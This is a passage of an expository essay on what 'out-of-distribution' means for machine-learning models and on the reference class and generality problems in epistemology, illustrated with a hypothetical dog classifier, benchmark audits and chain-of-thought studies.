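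The two sides disagree less about reliability than their titles suggest. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership says little about how well a model generalizes, and ask for better definitions. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that hull membership was a poor guide. Closeness to individual training images predicted correct answers better, and the effect was stronger in better models. So it's true that successful image classifiers extrapolate, if one means the hull in pixel space, and plausible that they interpolate, if one means that they do best near familiar examples in a space they have learned. Neither word implies anything about a user's image until someone specifies the space. (Researchers also say that a model is in the "interpolation regime" when it fits its training data perfectly, which is a third meaning.)

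### Robustness and four sources of failure

Freiesleben and Grote prefer to ask about robustness, because claims of "out-of-distribution generalization" don't specify which distribution the model should handle, how large a drop in performance is acceptable, or whether the model must first do well on the original distribution. They define a target as robust to a modifier if relevant interventions on the modifier, within a specified domain, change the target by no more than a specified tolerance.

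For the dog classifier, the target could be its accuracy and the modifier the share of night photographs, with a tolerance of five percentage points. Using the earlier figures of 98% by day and 70% by night, its accuracy is 95.2% when 10% of the images are night ones. Accuracy falls to 91% when the share is 25%, which is within the tolerance, and to 89.6% when it is 30%, which is not. The classifier is therefore robust over the domain from 10% to 25% but not from 10% to 30%. Every situation in the domain counts equally, so the classifier is not robust if even one situation exceeds the tolerance, however unlikely that situation is.

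Freiesleben and Grote illustrate the problem with four sources of failure:

- **Natural distribution shift.** A model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease matched certified ophthalmologists during development, but in Thai clinics it could not grade many images because of the lighting.
- **Performativity.** The model's predictions change the behaviour of the people it makes predictions about. A model of loan defaults was fair across groups at first, but within months disadvantaged groups were getting higher interest rates, because more privileged applicants had learned to game it.
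- **Shortcut learning.** The model relies on a cue that happens to predict the label in its data, such as hooks at the edges of X-ray images.
- **Adversarial attack.** Someone alters inputs to cause errors, for example by placing a coloured patch in front of a self-driving car's vision system.

This list sorts failures by their cause rather than by whether they involve covariate, label or concept shift. Performativity, for instance, can produce any of the three. Shortcut learning can cause failures even when the world hasn't changed. If the developers' photographs were an unrepresentative sample in which nearly every dog wore a leash, the classifier could fail on the population they had meant to sample. Different causes also need different fixes. Retraining on recent data is a sensible response to new lighting, but if the model's own predictions caused the shift, the retrained model will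 change people's behaviour again. There are stable points at which predictions cause no further shift, but only under demanding conditions.

### Models trained on vast or undisclosed data

One can look through the dog classifier's training albums, but large language models learn from enormous collections of text whose contents outsiders often don't know.

Even for the developer, "the training distribution" of such a model is partly a matter of choice. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, describe it as a mixture of domains, such as encyclopedias and web pages, with weights that the developer sets. A common method raises each domain's share of the corpus to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. With T = 3.33, which some developers have used for multilingual models, a language with 10% of the text in a two-language corpus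 makes up about 34% of the training data. Some developers also change the weights during training. A sentence can therefore be rare in the corpus but common in training, or common only in the early stages.

Researchers have tried to get around these difficulties by building a corpus in which they know what is new. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model from scratch, letter by letter, on TinyStories, a collection of simple GPT-4-generated stories with essentially no typos. Typos were therefore out-of-distribution for this model. They then gave it stories with typos in some of the words, and trained a sparse autoencoder, which re-describes the model's internal activity using a few active features out of a large set. As the share of misspelled words rose from zero to 100%, the number of active features grew almost steadily, by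 nearly 30% in total, which suggests that novelty comes in degrees.

Suresh and colleagues then added typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. With typos in only 5% of the questions' words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, that of GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. They describe these inputs as out-of-distribution too, but this is harder to accept because models trained on large amounts of web text have almost certainly seen many typos. A typo can also remove information that anyone would need to answer the question. The drop matters to users either way, but it doesn't establish that the questions were outside the training distribution.

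### Is chain-of-thought reasoning a mirage?

A dispute about chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, shows how much the definition of a case matters. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on letter-string puzzles. One operation moves each letter 13 places in the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and another moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate string.

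The models got the whole chain right 100% of the time on combinations of operations they had seen in training. When the training data included every combination except moving the first letter twice, they got that combination right 0.01% of the time, usually writing the correct intermediate string and then giving the wrong answer. They got 0% right with operations they had never seen. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning can be a mirage that comes from patterns in the training data.

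Their theoretical argument bounds the error on new data using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the training data contain none of the test combinations, this distance is 1, its maximum, whether the test combines familiar operations in a new way or uses entirely new operations. Ranking these tests by novelty therefore requires a finer measure.

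Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that the model had only about 600,000 parameters, and that the puzzles involve following a fixed procedure, with no opportunity to notice a mistake and try another approach. He adds that the paper does not compare the models with people, who also reason badly outside their own fields. The current version of the paper partly addresses the objection about size by including models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and fine-tuned models of 8 and 14 billion, which show similar trends. The objection about the task seems stronger, because the letter puzzles don't require a choice between approaches, whatever the size of the model.

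Fine-tuning with a very small proportion of the missing combinations, about 0.015%, was enough to repair the failures. Zhao and colleagues take this as further evidence that performance follows the training data. It could equally indicate that the models had already learned most of what they needed.

Theoretical work gives a reason to expect success on some new tasks. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, consider tasks that are new as a whole but consist of familiar steps. A model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German in two steps, without having seen an example of that task. The final answer can be wrong only if at least one step is wrong. If a model gets each of ten steps wrong at most 1% of the time when the earlier steps are correct,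 it gets at most 10% of final answers wrong. Liang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for the losses used in training, and in their experiments, models that wrote out their steps generalized to longer and unfamiliar combinations.

This is compatible with the letter puzzles. Zhao and colleagues trained their models on examples that moved the first letter to the end as the first step or as the second step, but never as both. If a model's second step depends on the whole instruction as well as the current string, that step was new too. Liang and colleagues require each state to contain the information needed for the next step, and found that tracking this information explicitly was crucial. It's less clear that their account describes large commercial models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a 2025 experiment in which replacing a model's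 correct written steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not reduce its performance on a formal reasoning task. If the written steps don't determine the answer, showing that each step is familiar does little to explain it.

### Overlap estimates and contamination

OODBench tests models that handle both images and text on objects that training is likely to have covered poorly, because they are incidental to the scene or appear in an unusual form. Lin and colleagues argue that looking for unseen categories no longer works, since these models learn from open-ended web data and few categories are clearly absent from it. They selected the objects using several models that score how well a description matches an image, and people then checked the selection. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, and the ten models they tested performed poorly on it.

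The benchmark reportedly has negligible overlap in meaning with the training data of open-source models. This comparison can't be made for closed models, so the evidence that the benchmark is out-of-distribution for them is that their performance falls in a similar way. This reasoning risks being circular, because if researchers pick out-of-distribution items that some models handle badly, it is unsurprising that other models handle them badly too. The benchmark does identify a kind of difficulty that many models share, but it might have causes other than a lack of similar training data.

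Conversely, a supposedly new case may be too familiar. Benchmark contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in the training data, so a model can score well by memorizing them. If a model has memorized the answers to a fifth of the questions and would get 60% of the others right, it will score 68%.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Having seen problems in training raises a model's score and faulty tests lower it, so the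 net effect is hard to determine. An audit can show that a model has seen a problem, for example if the model reproduces details that the question doesn't contain, but it is much harder to show that the model has seen nothing similar.

### Does "out-of-distribution" still mark a usable line?

The argument for dropping the term is that, for many current models, nobody outside the company that built them can check whether it applies. Zhao and colleagues concede that undisclosed training data limit how precisely they can test their own hypothesis on commercial models. Lin and colleagues think the boundary is ill-defined for models that work with open-ended concepts, which would be a problem even with full access to the data. In some recent work on detection, researchers count misclassified inputs as out-of-distribution and correctly classified ones as in-distribution. If the term is used that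 way, "models fail out of distribution" is true by definition and can't help anyone predict a failure.

The argument for keeping the term is that the difficulty concerns only one particular reference distribution. In TinyStories and the letter puzzles, researchers know what is new, and the term supports predictions that could have turned out false. Even for closed models, a problem written after training ended is new in a limited sense, because it can't be in the training data, though it may closely resemble older problems. More importantly, the test distribution can be the reference instead. A user who knows that the developers tested a classifier on family albums can ask whether a night photograph is like the tested images without knowing anything about the training data.

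The second argument is stronger, but it justifies "out-of-distribution" only as a relative term. When the training data are secret, usually no one can verify that an input is "out-of-distribution for this model." A user could check and act on the claim that an input is "unlike the images in the test report, because it was taken in infrared."

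## The reference class problem and the generality problem

An infrared photograph may also show a garden and have been taken with a cheap camera on a Tuesday. A user who wants to know how often the dog classifier is right about images like this one has to decide which of these features matter, because the success rate may differ for each combination. Philosophers call the set of cases used to judge a single case its reference class, and they call the difficulty of choosing that set the reference class problem.

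John Venn noted in 1876 that every individual has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. His example was John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, whose estimated chance of living to sixty-one depends on whether one counts Englishmen, fifty-year-olds or consumptives. Hans Reichenbach later named this the reference class problem.

Suppose the user's image is a night photograph of a garden, lit by a flash, and the developers tested the classifier on 1,000 images. The user could look up any of these success rates:

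| Reference class | Test images | Correct | Success rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 1,000 | 952 | 95.2% | 4.3 points |
| Garden images | 200 | 194 | 97% | 9.6 points |
| Night images | 100 | 70 | 70% | 13.6 points |
| Night images with flash | 20 | 18 | 90% | 30.4 points |
| Night images of gardens with flash | 2 | 1 | 50% | 96 points |

The margins come from Hoeffding's bound at 95% confidence, applied to each class separately. All the counts are accurate and the image belongs to all five classes. But a user who judges the output by the counts for garden images would trust it, while one who uses the counts for night images probably wouldn't.

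### Hájek's argument

Alan Hájek argued in 2007, in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too*, that the problem arises in some form for the other main interpretations of probability as well as for the view that probabilities are frequencies. The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, and the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The logical interpretation measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, so the result depends on which evidence one uses. A propensity is the tendency of a kind of set-up to produce an outcome, and any one set-up belongs to many kinds. A subjectivist who permits any coherent degrees of belief escapes the problem, but Hájek objected that this view leaves unclear why probabilities should guide decisions.

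Hájek's remedy was to treat conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually start from unconditional probabilities and use them to define the probability of A given B as P(A and B) / P(B). On his view, "the probability that the classifier is right about this image" is an incomplete phrase, like "Ann is taller". The probability that it is right can be 70% given a night photograph and 90% given a night photograph with flash, without any conflict.

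This conclusion about probability in general matches the earlier one about reliability. Hájek thought it dissolved the question of which probability is the real one. He conceded that it leaves open how confident the user should be, because the user can act on only one of the figures.

### The narrowest class with adequate statistics

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics. A narrower class reflects more of what one knows about the case. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, cites formal results according to which choosing the narrowest class minimizes the difference between the prediction and the actual value.

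However, each feature added to the description removes test cases from the class. In the table, the margin grows from about 4 points to 96 as the class shrinks from 1,000 images to two. Twenty yes-or-no features can be combined in over a million ways, so 1,000 test images would leave at least 99.9% of the combinations empty. The narrowest possible class contains only the user's image, and no statistics exist for it.

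In 1991, officers at New York's JFK airport caught Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen, carrying 427.7 grams of heroin. The evidence showed that he had made at least seven earlier trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had carried. The court first used Shonubi alone as the reference class and multiplied 427.7 grams by eight, which gives about 3.4 kilograms, but the judgment did not stand because it lacked "specific evidence". A later estimate used the loads of 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between his first and last trips. Legal scholars asked why the class should not be all smugglers at that airport, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and using toll collectors there as the class would have given a very different estimate.

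Reichenbach's rule doesn't settle such disputes. Hájek pointed out that classes can't all be ranked by narrowness. Men who weigh more than 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower classes than men, but neither is narrower than the other. He also thought the rule's requirement of "reliable statistics" was vague. Buchholz partly disagrees and suggests that when the aim is prediction, statistics are reliable to the extent that they lead to accurate predictions.

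In 1971, Wesley Salmon proposed another limit on narrowness, which was to split a class only by features that change the probability of the outcome, and to stop when no remaining feature does. He called the resulting class homogeneous. If the day of the week makes no difference to the classifier's accuracy, Tuesday's photographs stay with the rest. But the smaller the sample, the harder it is to tell whether a feature makes a difference. The classifier got one of two night-time flash photographs of gardens right, and two photographs are too few to show that gardens matter.

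### Can a deep network choose the class?

A neural network learns which features of an image to use, so it seems to select a reference class without human help. Buchholz argues that in some settings it does this well enough to avoid the reference class problem. Classical statistical methods have trouble with images because each image has thousands of pixel values. A classical model that uses all the relevant values will fit chance patterns in the sample, and one that uses only a few will leave out relevant information. Large deep networks, by contrast, can often fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well.

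His explanation starts from the training procedure, which keeps adjusting the network as long as doing so reduces its errors on the training data. Buchholz infers that the finished network uses every feature that helps with prediction. The procedure also tends towards simple solutions, which give little or no weight to features that don't help. If both are true, the network puts each image in a narrow class defined by all and only the relevant features, much as Salmon's criterion requires. Buchholz limits the claim to prediction from large, high-dimensional datasets, and to networks that work reliably.

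The argument also assumes that training cases and new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose that every dog in the training albums wears a leash and no other picture contains one. A network can reach zero training error by using the leash alone, and a tendency towards simple solutions may lead it to ignore the animal's outline. This is not a mistake for albums, because the outline does not change the probability of a dog once we know whether there is a leash. The class of images with a leash is therefore homogeneous, and so is the class without one.

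No animal in a wildlife camera's images wears a leash, so the class of images without a leash now mixes dogs with foxes and empty fields, and the outline matters a great deal. Whether a class is homogeneous depends on the distribution, so the training data can only show which classes are homogeneous in the distribution the data came from. Buchholz's solution works for new photographs from the same albums, but not for images from the wildlife camera.

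Even without a distribution shift, the user needs to know something the network isn't trained to predict. The network uses features that predict whether an image contains a dog, but whether its output is right may depend on other features, such as how dark the image is. The network's features in effect assign the image to a reference class, but the user still needs one for the output. Someone could train a second model to predict the first one's errors, but it would need examples of those errors from the distribution where the user works.

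### Conee and Feldman's generality problem

Process reliabilists must similarly choose which type of process to use when describing how someone formed a belief. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes there is one near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, but they belong to many types of process. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, and judging that a maple is nearby from a view of maple-like leaves is much more reliable. Identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction is generally unreliable, and Smith is doing that too, since a window is solid.

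Until reliabilists say which type has to be reliable, Conee and Feldman argue, their theory has no implications about whether Smith's belief is justified. (The philosopher Stefan Buijsman separates this from the question of which range of cases to count once someone has chosen the type.)

The user who believes the classifier's output is in the same position as Smith. They are trusting software, an image classifier, this classifier, this classifier on a night photograph, and this classifier on this one image. Trusting this classifier on this one image is a type with a single instance, so it is 100% reliable if the output is right and 0% reliable if it is wrong, and every true belief would be justified. Trusting software is so broad a type that it groups a pocket calculator's answers with a horoscope app's.

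Conee and Feldman set three demands for a solution:

- **It must be principled.** Reliabilists need a general rule for selecting the type, not a choice made afresh for each example to match what people already think. Otherwise, the theory is like the claim that "the suitable type of horse" wins races, from someone who calls a horse suitable after seeing it win. The rule may be vague where the notion of justification is vague.
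- **It must give sensible verdicts.** The reliability of the selected types should correspond to how well justified the beliefs are.
- **It must remain true to reliabilism.** A theory that recognized only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", might give sensible verdicts, but the assessment of the evidence would be doing all the work.

Conee and Feldman considered types drawn from common sense, science and conversational context. They found that none met all three demands, and called the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak". Common-sense types are too numerous and too broad. For example, a quick glance is enough to justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Scientific types are also numerous, since one act of seeing is an electrochemical process, an organic process and a visual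 process.

### Typing by evidence

In 2006 Juan Comesaña proposed that the relevant type is believing a given proposition based on given evidence. For the user, the type is believing that the image contains a dog because the classifier output "dog".

The proposal has an advantage over using the classifier's overall accuracy. On the camera described earlier, where only 1% of images contained a dog, the classifier was 95% accurate but only 16% of its "dog" outputs were right. If the relevant cases come from that camera, Comesaña's type is 16% reliable and the user's belief is unjustified, which seems correct. If the user also takes into account that the photograph was taken at night, the evidence changes and so does the type.

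Comesaña's solution uses evidence only to identify the type. The type's success rate still decides whether the belief is justified, so bringing in evidence doesn't violate the third demand. Comesaña added that the generality problem isn't peculiar to reliabilism. Evidentialists such as Conee and Feldman distinguish between having good evidence for a belief and basing the belief on it, and he argued that they need an answer to the generality problem to explain the difference.

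A more serious difficulty is that some propositions cannot be false. Anyone who believes that 2 × 2 = 4 is right, whatever they base the belief on, so every type that covers only this belief is 100% reliable. Jack Lyons gives the example of someone who multiplies numbers by adding them. This gives the right answer for 2 × 2, but among the 100 ordered pairs of digits from 0 to 9, the only other product it gets right is 0 × 0. Few people would call the belief that 2 × 2 = 4 justified if someone reached it this way.

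### Typing by algorithm

Lyons proposes typing a process by its algorithm, the detailed procedure that turns inputs into outputs, and by the values of any psychological parameters that affect how the procedure runs. Adding two numbers to find their product is then one type, whatever the numbers, and it is unreliable across the pairs of digits. The rule is principled, and it excludes the day of the week unless the day affects the person's thinking.

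The user's own algorithm is simply to read the label and believe it. The user's psychology need not change when the photographs get darker, so beliefs about day and night photographs can belong to the same type. One could instead count the classifier as part of the process, although this extends the proposal beyond the psychology it was designed for. The algorithm then includes the function f, and a night photograph is another input to f.

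Lyons's rule clearly identifies f as the process the user relies on. But as the argument about distributions showed, f has no single reliability, so the rule leaves open whether to judge f by its success on album photographs or on wildlife footage. The reliability of adding two numbers to find their product also depends in principle on the cases, since the method would always work for someone who only ever met 2 × 2.

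### Everyday categories

Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, looks for the relevant type in how people ordinarily classify events. He draws on experiments from the 1970s by Eleanor Rosch and colleagues, in which people preferred categories of intermediate breadth, calling an object a chair more readily than a piece of furniture or a kitchen chair. Knowing that something is furniture allows few useful inferences, and knowing that it is a kitchen chair adds little to knowing that it is a chair. Rosch calls this intermediate level the basic level and identifies it as the broadest one at which people would list a cluster of shared attributes.

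Olsson expects the same of belief-forming processes. He predicts that people shown a picture of Wilma looking at a tree in daylight will describe her as seeing a tree, not as perceiving something or as seeing clearly. When reliability is the only attribute of interest, his rule selects the broadest category that people would list as reliable or unreliable.

Olsson reads Conee and Feldman as predicting that, unless someone mentions a type, people will classify the process in different ways and disagree about its reliability. He had already concluded in *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (2011) that philosophical debate alone could not settle this. He later suggested showing about twenty short scenes to two groups, one judging whether the person's belief is justified and the other whether the person formed it reliably. Martin Jönsson then ran related experiments and reported that people's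 names for belief-forming processes do have a basic level, and that their judgments of reliability at that level correlate strongly with their judgments of justification.

The basic level is less clear for someone who reads a classifier's output. "The app said so" is a plausible candidate, but it is nearly as broad as trusting software. Goldman's main objection to Olsson also applies here. Seeing someone is reliable, seeing someone who is partly hidden is not, and seeing someone whose body is hidden but whose face is visible is reliable again. The classifier's success rate similarly falls from 95.2% for all images to 70% at night, then rises to 90% at night with flash. A rule that stops at the broadest category people regard as reliable would leave out the 70% success rate at night.

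People may well agree about which beliefs are justified because they agree about everyday categories. That agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, especially about technology so new that few people have learned when it fails.

### The broadest homogeneous type

James Beebe (2004) adapts Salmon's idea of homogeneity. He first requires that all instances of a process type solve the same information-processing problem, using the same algorithm and the same cognitive architecture. This still allows types defined by irrelevant details, such as happening on a Wednesday, so he adds a statistical condition. A feature is statistically relevant to a type if the instances with that feature produce true beliefs at a different rate from the type as a whole. A type is homogeneous if no feature is statistically relevant to it. The type that matters for a given belief is the broadest homogeneous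 one that includes the process that produced the belief.

If we count the classifier as part of the process, this looks promising. Night is relevant because it reduces the success rate from 95.2% to 70%, and flash is relevant because using it at night raises the rate to 90%. Wednesdays presumably make no difference. The user would keep adding features until the rate stopped changing, leaving a type that was neither too broad nor cluttered with irrelevant details.

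Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, proved that the splitting never stops anywhere useful:

1. Suppose that Beebe's rule selects the type T for some belief. T is then homogeneous.
2. Suppose also that the belief is true. Let T+ consist of all the instances of T that produced true beliefs. This belief is one of them, so T+ is not empty, and its reliability is 100%.
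3. T+ satisfies Beebe's first requirement, because all its instances are instances of T and therefore share the same problem, algorithm and architecture.
4. If T's reliability were less than 100%, producing a true belief would be a statistically relevant feature, and T would not be homogeneous. T's reliability must therefore be 100%.
5. If the belief is false, the same reasoning about T−, the instances that produced false beliefs, shows that T's reliability must be 0%.

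So whenever the rule selects a type, true beliefs count as perfectly reliable and false ones as perfectly unreliable. A true belief formed by wishful thinking would then be justified. If the rule selects no type for such a belief, the theory doesn't determine whether it is justified. In the classifier example, the rule could never select the class of night photographs with flash, and so could never yield the 90% figure, because that class can be split into the eighteen photographs the classifier got right and the two it got wrong.

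### Attempts to repair the rule

Ignoring small differences does not help. Suppose a feature counts as relevant only if it moves the success rate across the threshold for being reliable. If T is below the threshold and the belief is true, T+ is above it, so T is still not homogeneous. Suppose instead that a feature counts only if it changes the success rate by more than some margin. If T's reliability is 70%, T− differs from it by 70 points, and if it is 30%, T+ does. One of the two always differs by at least 50 points, so any margin below 50 points leads to the same collapse.

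Salmon excluded features that one cannot identify without referring to the outcome, but Beebe left this condition out. Restoring it blocks the proof, since "produced a true belief" refers to the outcome. Dutant and Olsson then imagine a man who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. His method is poor, but it succeeds much more often near maple trees, and "near maple trees" doesn't obviously refer to the truth of his belief. Even if it did, his method would also succeed more often "near traces of maple DNA". The repaired rule may therefore select a reliable type and count his belief as justified. Similarly, a classifier that outputs "dog" for every four-legged animal would nearly always be right at a dog show.

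The underlying problem, they argue, is that Salmon's method was designed to find the probability of a single event in its actual circumstances. A belief can have a high probability of being true merely because the circumstances are favourable. (Cases involving fake barns raise the opposite worry, that unfavourable surroundings can make a good method unreliable.) This is a strong objection to the rule as an account of justification. It should matter less to a user who only wants to decide whether to act on an output, because that decision depends on the probability in the actual circumstances, favourable or not.

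Another repair is to allow only natural kinds, meaning categories that figure in scientific laws. The images a classifier gets right are unlikely to form a natural kind, so this would exclude them. But psychology, neurology and chemistry classify the same process differently, and Dutant and Olsson see no reason to expect that combining categories from these sciences would give natural kinds or a single broadest type.

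They also show that the original rule may select several types at once. Suppose the classifier is right about flash photographs and about close-ups, and wrong only about distant shots without flash. A close-up taken with flash then belongs to two broadest homogeneous types, flash photographs and close-ups, and neither contains the other. This is a less serious problem than the collapse, because both types have a reliability of 100%. The rates must agree in any such case, because the instances that belong to both types are a subtype of each, and a homogeneous type has the same success rate as all its subtypes.

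Samuel Kampa later proposed a new statistical solution meant to avoid Dutant and Olsson's objections, but a paper in the journal *Episteme* rejected that one too.

### Beliefs that rest on several pieces of evidence

All these proposals assume that some type gives the right verdict and that the task is to find it. Baker-Hytch (2018), in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, denies this for beliefs that people infer from a complicated body of evidence. He uses "warrant" in Plantinga's sense. He points out that the problem also affects theories on which knowledge requires that a belief could not easily have been false. To apply such a theory, one must specify which method of forming the belief to hold fixed when considering what could easily have happened.

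In his example, a historian concludes that King Alberich freed the Mythrian slaves. The evidence includes a chronicle that dates their release, coins from their new homeland that thank Alberich, and a complaint that he gave away the kingdom's "most valuable commodities". The conclusion is true and appears well supported. But an assassin had missed Alberich by millimetres. If Alberich had died, the slaves would have freed themselves in a revolt. Other evidence, including a tomb inscription about his life's purpose, would then have misled the historian into the same conclusion.

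If the type is drawing conclusions from historical evidence, the historian could easily have been wrong. If the type is drawing this conclusion from exactly these documents and coins, the misleading evidence no longer counts, but the type is so narrow that it may have only one instance. A user who combines a classifier's output with the location of the camera, the time of night and a neighbour's report of a stray dog has a similar problem, because nobody has a success rate for that combination.

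### Degrees of belief

A reliabilist could also drop the question of whether a belief is justified and ask how confident the user should be. Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, develops a theory of this kind. It scores a degree of belief by its closeness to the truth, for example with the Brier score, which in his version is

accuracy = 1 − (truth value − degree of belief)²

where the truth value is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. The reliability of a degree of belief is its average accuracy over the situations that are relevantly similar to the believer's. Beddor proves that, for a standard family of scoring methods, the most reliable degree of belief in a proposition equals the share of those situations in which it is true. When people learn something new, and it is clear to them what they have learned, the most reliable policy open to them is to go by the share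 among the situations in which they would have learned the same thing.

After a "dog" output, the user should be 95% confident if the relevant situations involve albums in which half the photographs contain a dog, but 16% confident if they involve the camera, where 1% of photographs do. On that camera, a confidence of 95% would have an average accuracy of 0.24, compared with 0.86 for 16%.

The theory also explains why users cannot establish a classifier's reliability just by trusting it. Beddor discusses Roxanne, who reads her car's fuel gauge each day, believes what it shows, and infers each time that the gauge was right. By the end of the week, she concludes that it is reliable. Beddor argues that her only evidence is the readings, and that she should be no more confident in the gauge than the readings alone warrant. A user who accepted a hundred outputs without checking any would have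 no better grounds for calling the classifier accurate.

This is more informative than a verdict of justified or unjustified, but it does not supply a reference class. Beddor leaves open whether the relevantly similar situations are those that could easily have arisen or those in which conditions are normal. He also does not address the generality problem, which arises for his theory too. He represents a way of updating as a function from situations to degrees of belief, and a single change of mind fits many such functions. A user who becomes 95% confident on reading "dog" might be following a policy for all photographs or one for daylight photographs only.

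### One model, two harnesses

The choice of type matters in practice when a product combines a model with other software. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tasks, passing information to it and carrying out its actions. Suppose a testing organisation runs one model twice on the same interactive tasks. The model completes 60% of them with the organisation's standard harness and 90% with a harness from the model's developer, which manages the information available to the model differently as it works.

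In everyday terms, both tests involve "using the model", but that category has no single score. If we extend Lyons's rule to machines, the harness is part of the algorithm, so the organisation has tested two processes that share a model. Salmon's criterion also separates the two processes, because changing the harness changes the score by 30 points.

The 60% is the better figure for comparing this model with others, provided that the others are tested with the same standard harness. A user who has already chosen the model relies on the harness, settings and instructions as well as the model itself. If their application uses the developer's harness, the 90% comes from a process more like the one they rely on. If a company has connected the model to its own software, both tests may have used processes quite different from the company's, and its customers may not know how the software works.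 Even a user whose harness matches the one tested has only a score on the organisation's tasks, and still needs to know how often the process succeeds on tasks like their own.

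## Relevant alternatives, barn facades and safety from error

A user who knows exactly which process they rely on, and how often it succeeds, may still wonder which mistakes it could have made this time. Some epistemologists start from those possible mistakes and hold that people know something if they can rule out the possibilities in which it would be false, or at least the ones that matter in their situation. A relevant alternative is a possibility that a believer has to rule out.

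### Zebras and painted mules

Dretske (1970), in *Epistemic Operators*, imagines a father who tells his son that the animals in a zoo pen are zebras. They look like zebras, and the sign on the pen labels them as zebras. If they are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo has disguised as zebras. But the father has not checked for a disguise, and their stripes are no evidence against one, since disguised mules would have stripes too. Dretske concludes that the father knows they are zebras but does not know that they are not disguised mules.

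This conflicts with the principle, accepted by many philosophers, that anyone who knows one thing and knows that it entails another also knows the other. Sceptics use the principle to argue that people who cannot rule out that they are dreaming do not know they are sitting on a chair. Dretske rejects it by comparing knowledge with explanation. If Brenda skipped dessert because she was full, that explains why she didn't order any. It does not explain why she didn't order some and throw it at the waiter, even though ordering none entails not doing that. Explanations depend on which alternatives are being contrasted, and Dretske thinks knowledge does too. The relevant alternatives are those that "might have been realized in the existing circumstances" if things had gone differently, a definition he admitted was not very illuminating. Stine (1976) agrees that in an honest zoo, under normal circumstances,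 a visitor does not need to reject the hypothesis that the animal is a painted mule.

Contrasts also matter for the dog classifier. If all the test images without dogs showed empty gardens, a score of 95% is evidence that the classifier can tell a dog from an empty garden. A user whose street has foxes needs to know that the image shows a dog rather than a fox, and the score provides almost no evidence about that.

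### Henry and the barns

*Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976) gives the best-known example. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn in good light and believes it is a barn. Most people would agree that he knows this. But the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has not come across any, and happens to be looking at a real barn. Goldman expects people who learn about the facades to withdraw the claim that Henry knows.

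Henry has the same evidence in both versions, and in both a barn causes his true belief. Goldman explains the difference by saying that knowing requires telling the actual situation apart from every relevant one in which the belief is false. A facade could have stood on that site in either version, but the possibility is relevant in the one with facades nearby. Likewise, if Judy has an identical twin who might well have been walking down this street, Sam knows that he has seen Judy only if he would not have mistaken the twin for her.

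Goldman did not settle how near the facades must be for the possibility of seeing one to be relevant. He asked whether it would be relevant if all the facades were in Sweden, or if Sweden had once had a single facade that no longer exists.

### Brandom's nested regions

Robert Brandom, in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism* (1998), used this to argue against the idea that reliability is a plain fact about a believer and their surroundings. He placed Henry's county inside a state, the state inside a country, and so on, with a different share of facades at each level. The figures below are invented. Each region includes the ones listed above it, and Henry calls every barn and every facade a barn.

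| Region | Real barns | Facades | Share of Henry's "barn" beliefs that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| County | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| State | 1,900 | 100 | 95% |
| Country | 20,000 | 60,000 | 25% |
| Continent | 1,940,000 | 60,000 | 97% |

If reliability requires being right 90% of the time, Henry is unreliable in the county, reliable in the state, unreliable in the country and reliable on the continent. He is in all four at once, with the same eyesight and the same method. Choosing a process type does not settle which region to use, because the type is already fixed as judging barns by sight from the road. Brandom concluded that the physical facts do not favour any one region. In his view, someone who calls Henry reliable endorses an inference from "Henry believes it is a barn" to "it is a barn", and so expresses a willingness to rely on Henry.

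Reliabilists can reply, as Hájek did about conditional probabilities, that the four figures do not conflict. But that reply does not settle whether Henry knows he is looking at a barn, unless knowledge, like the figures, is relative to a region.

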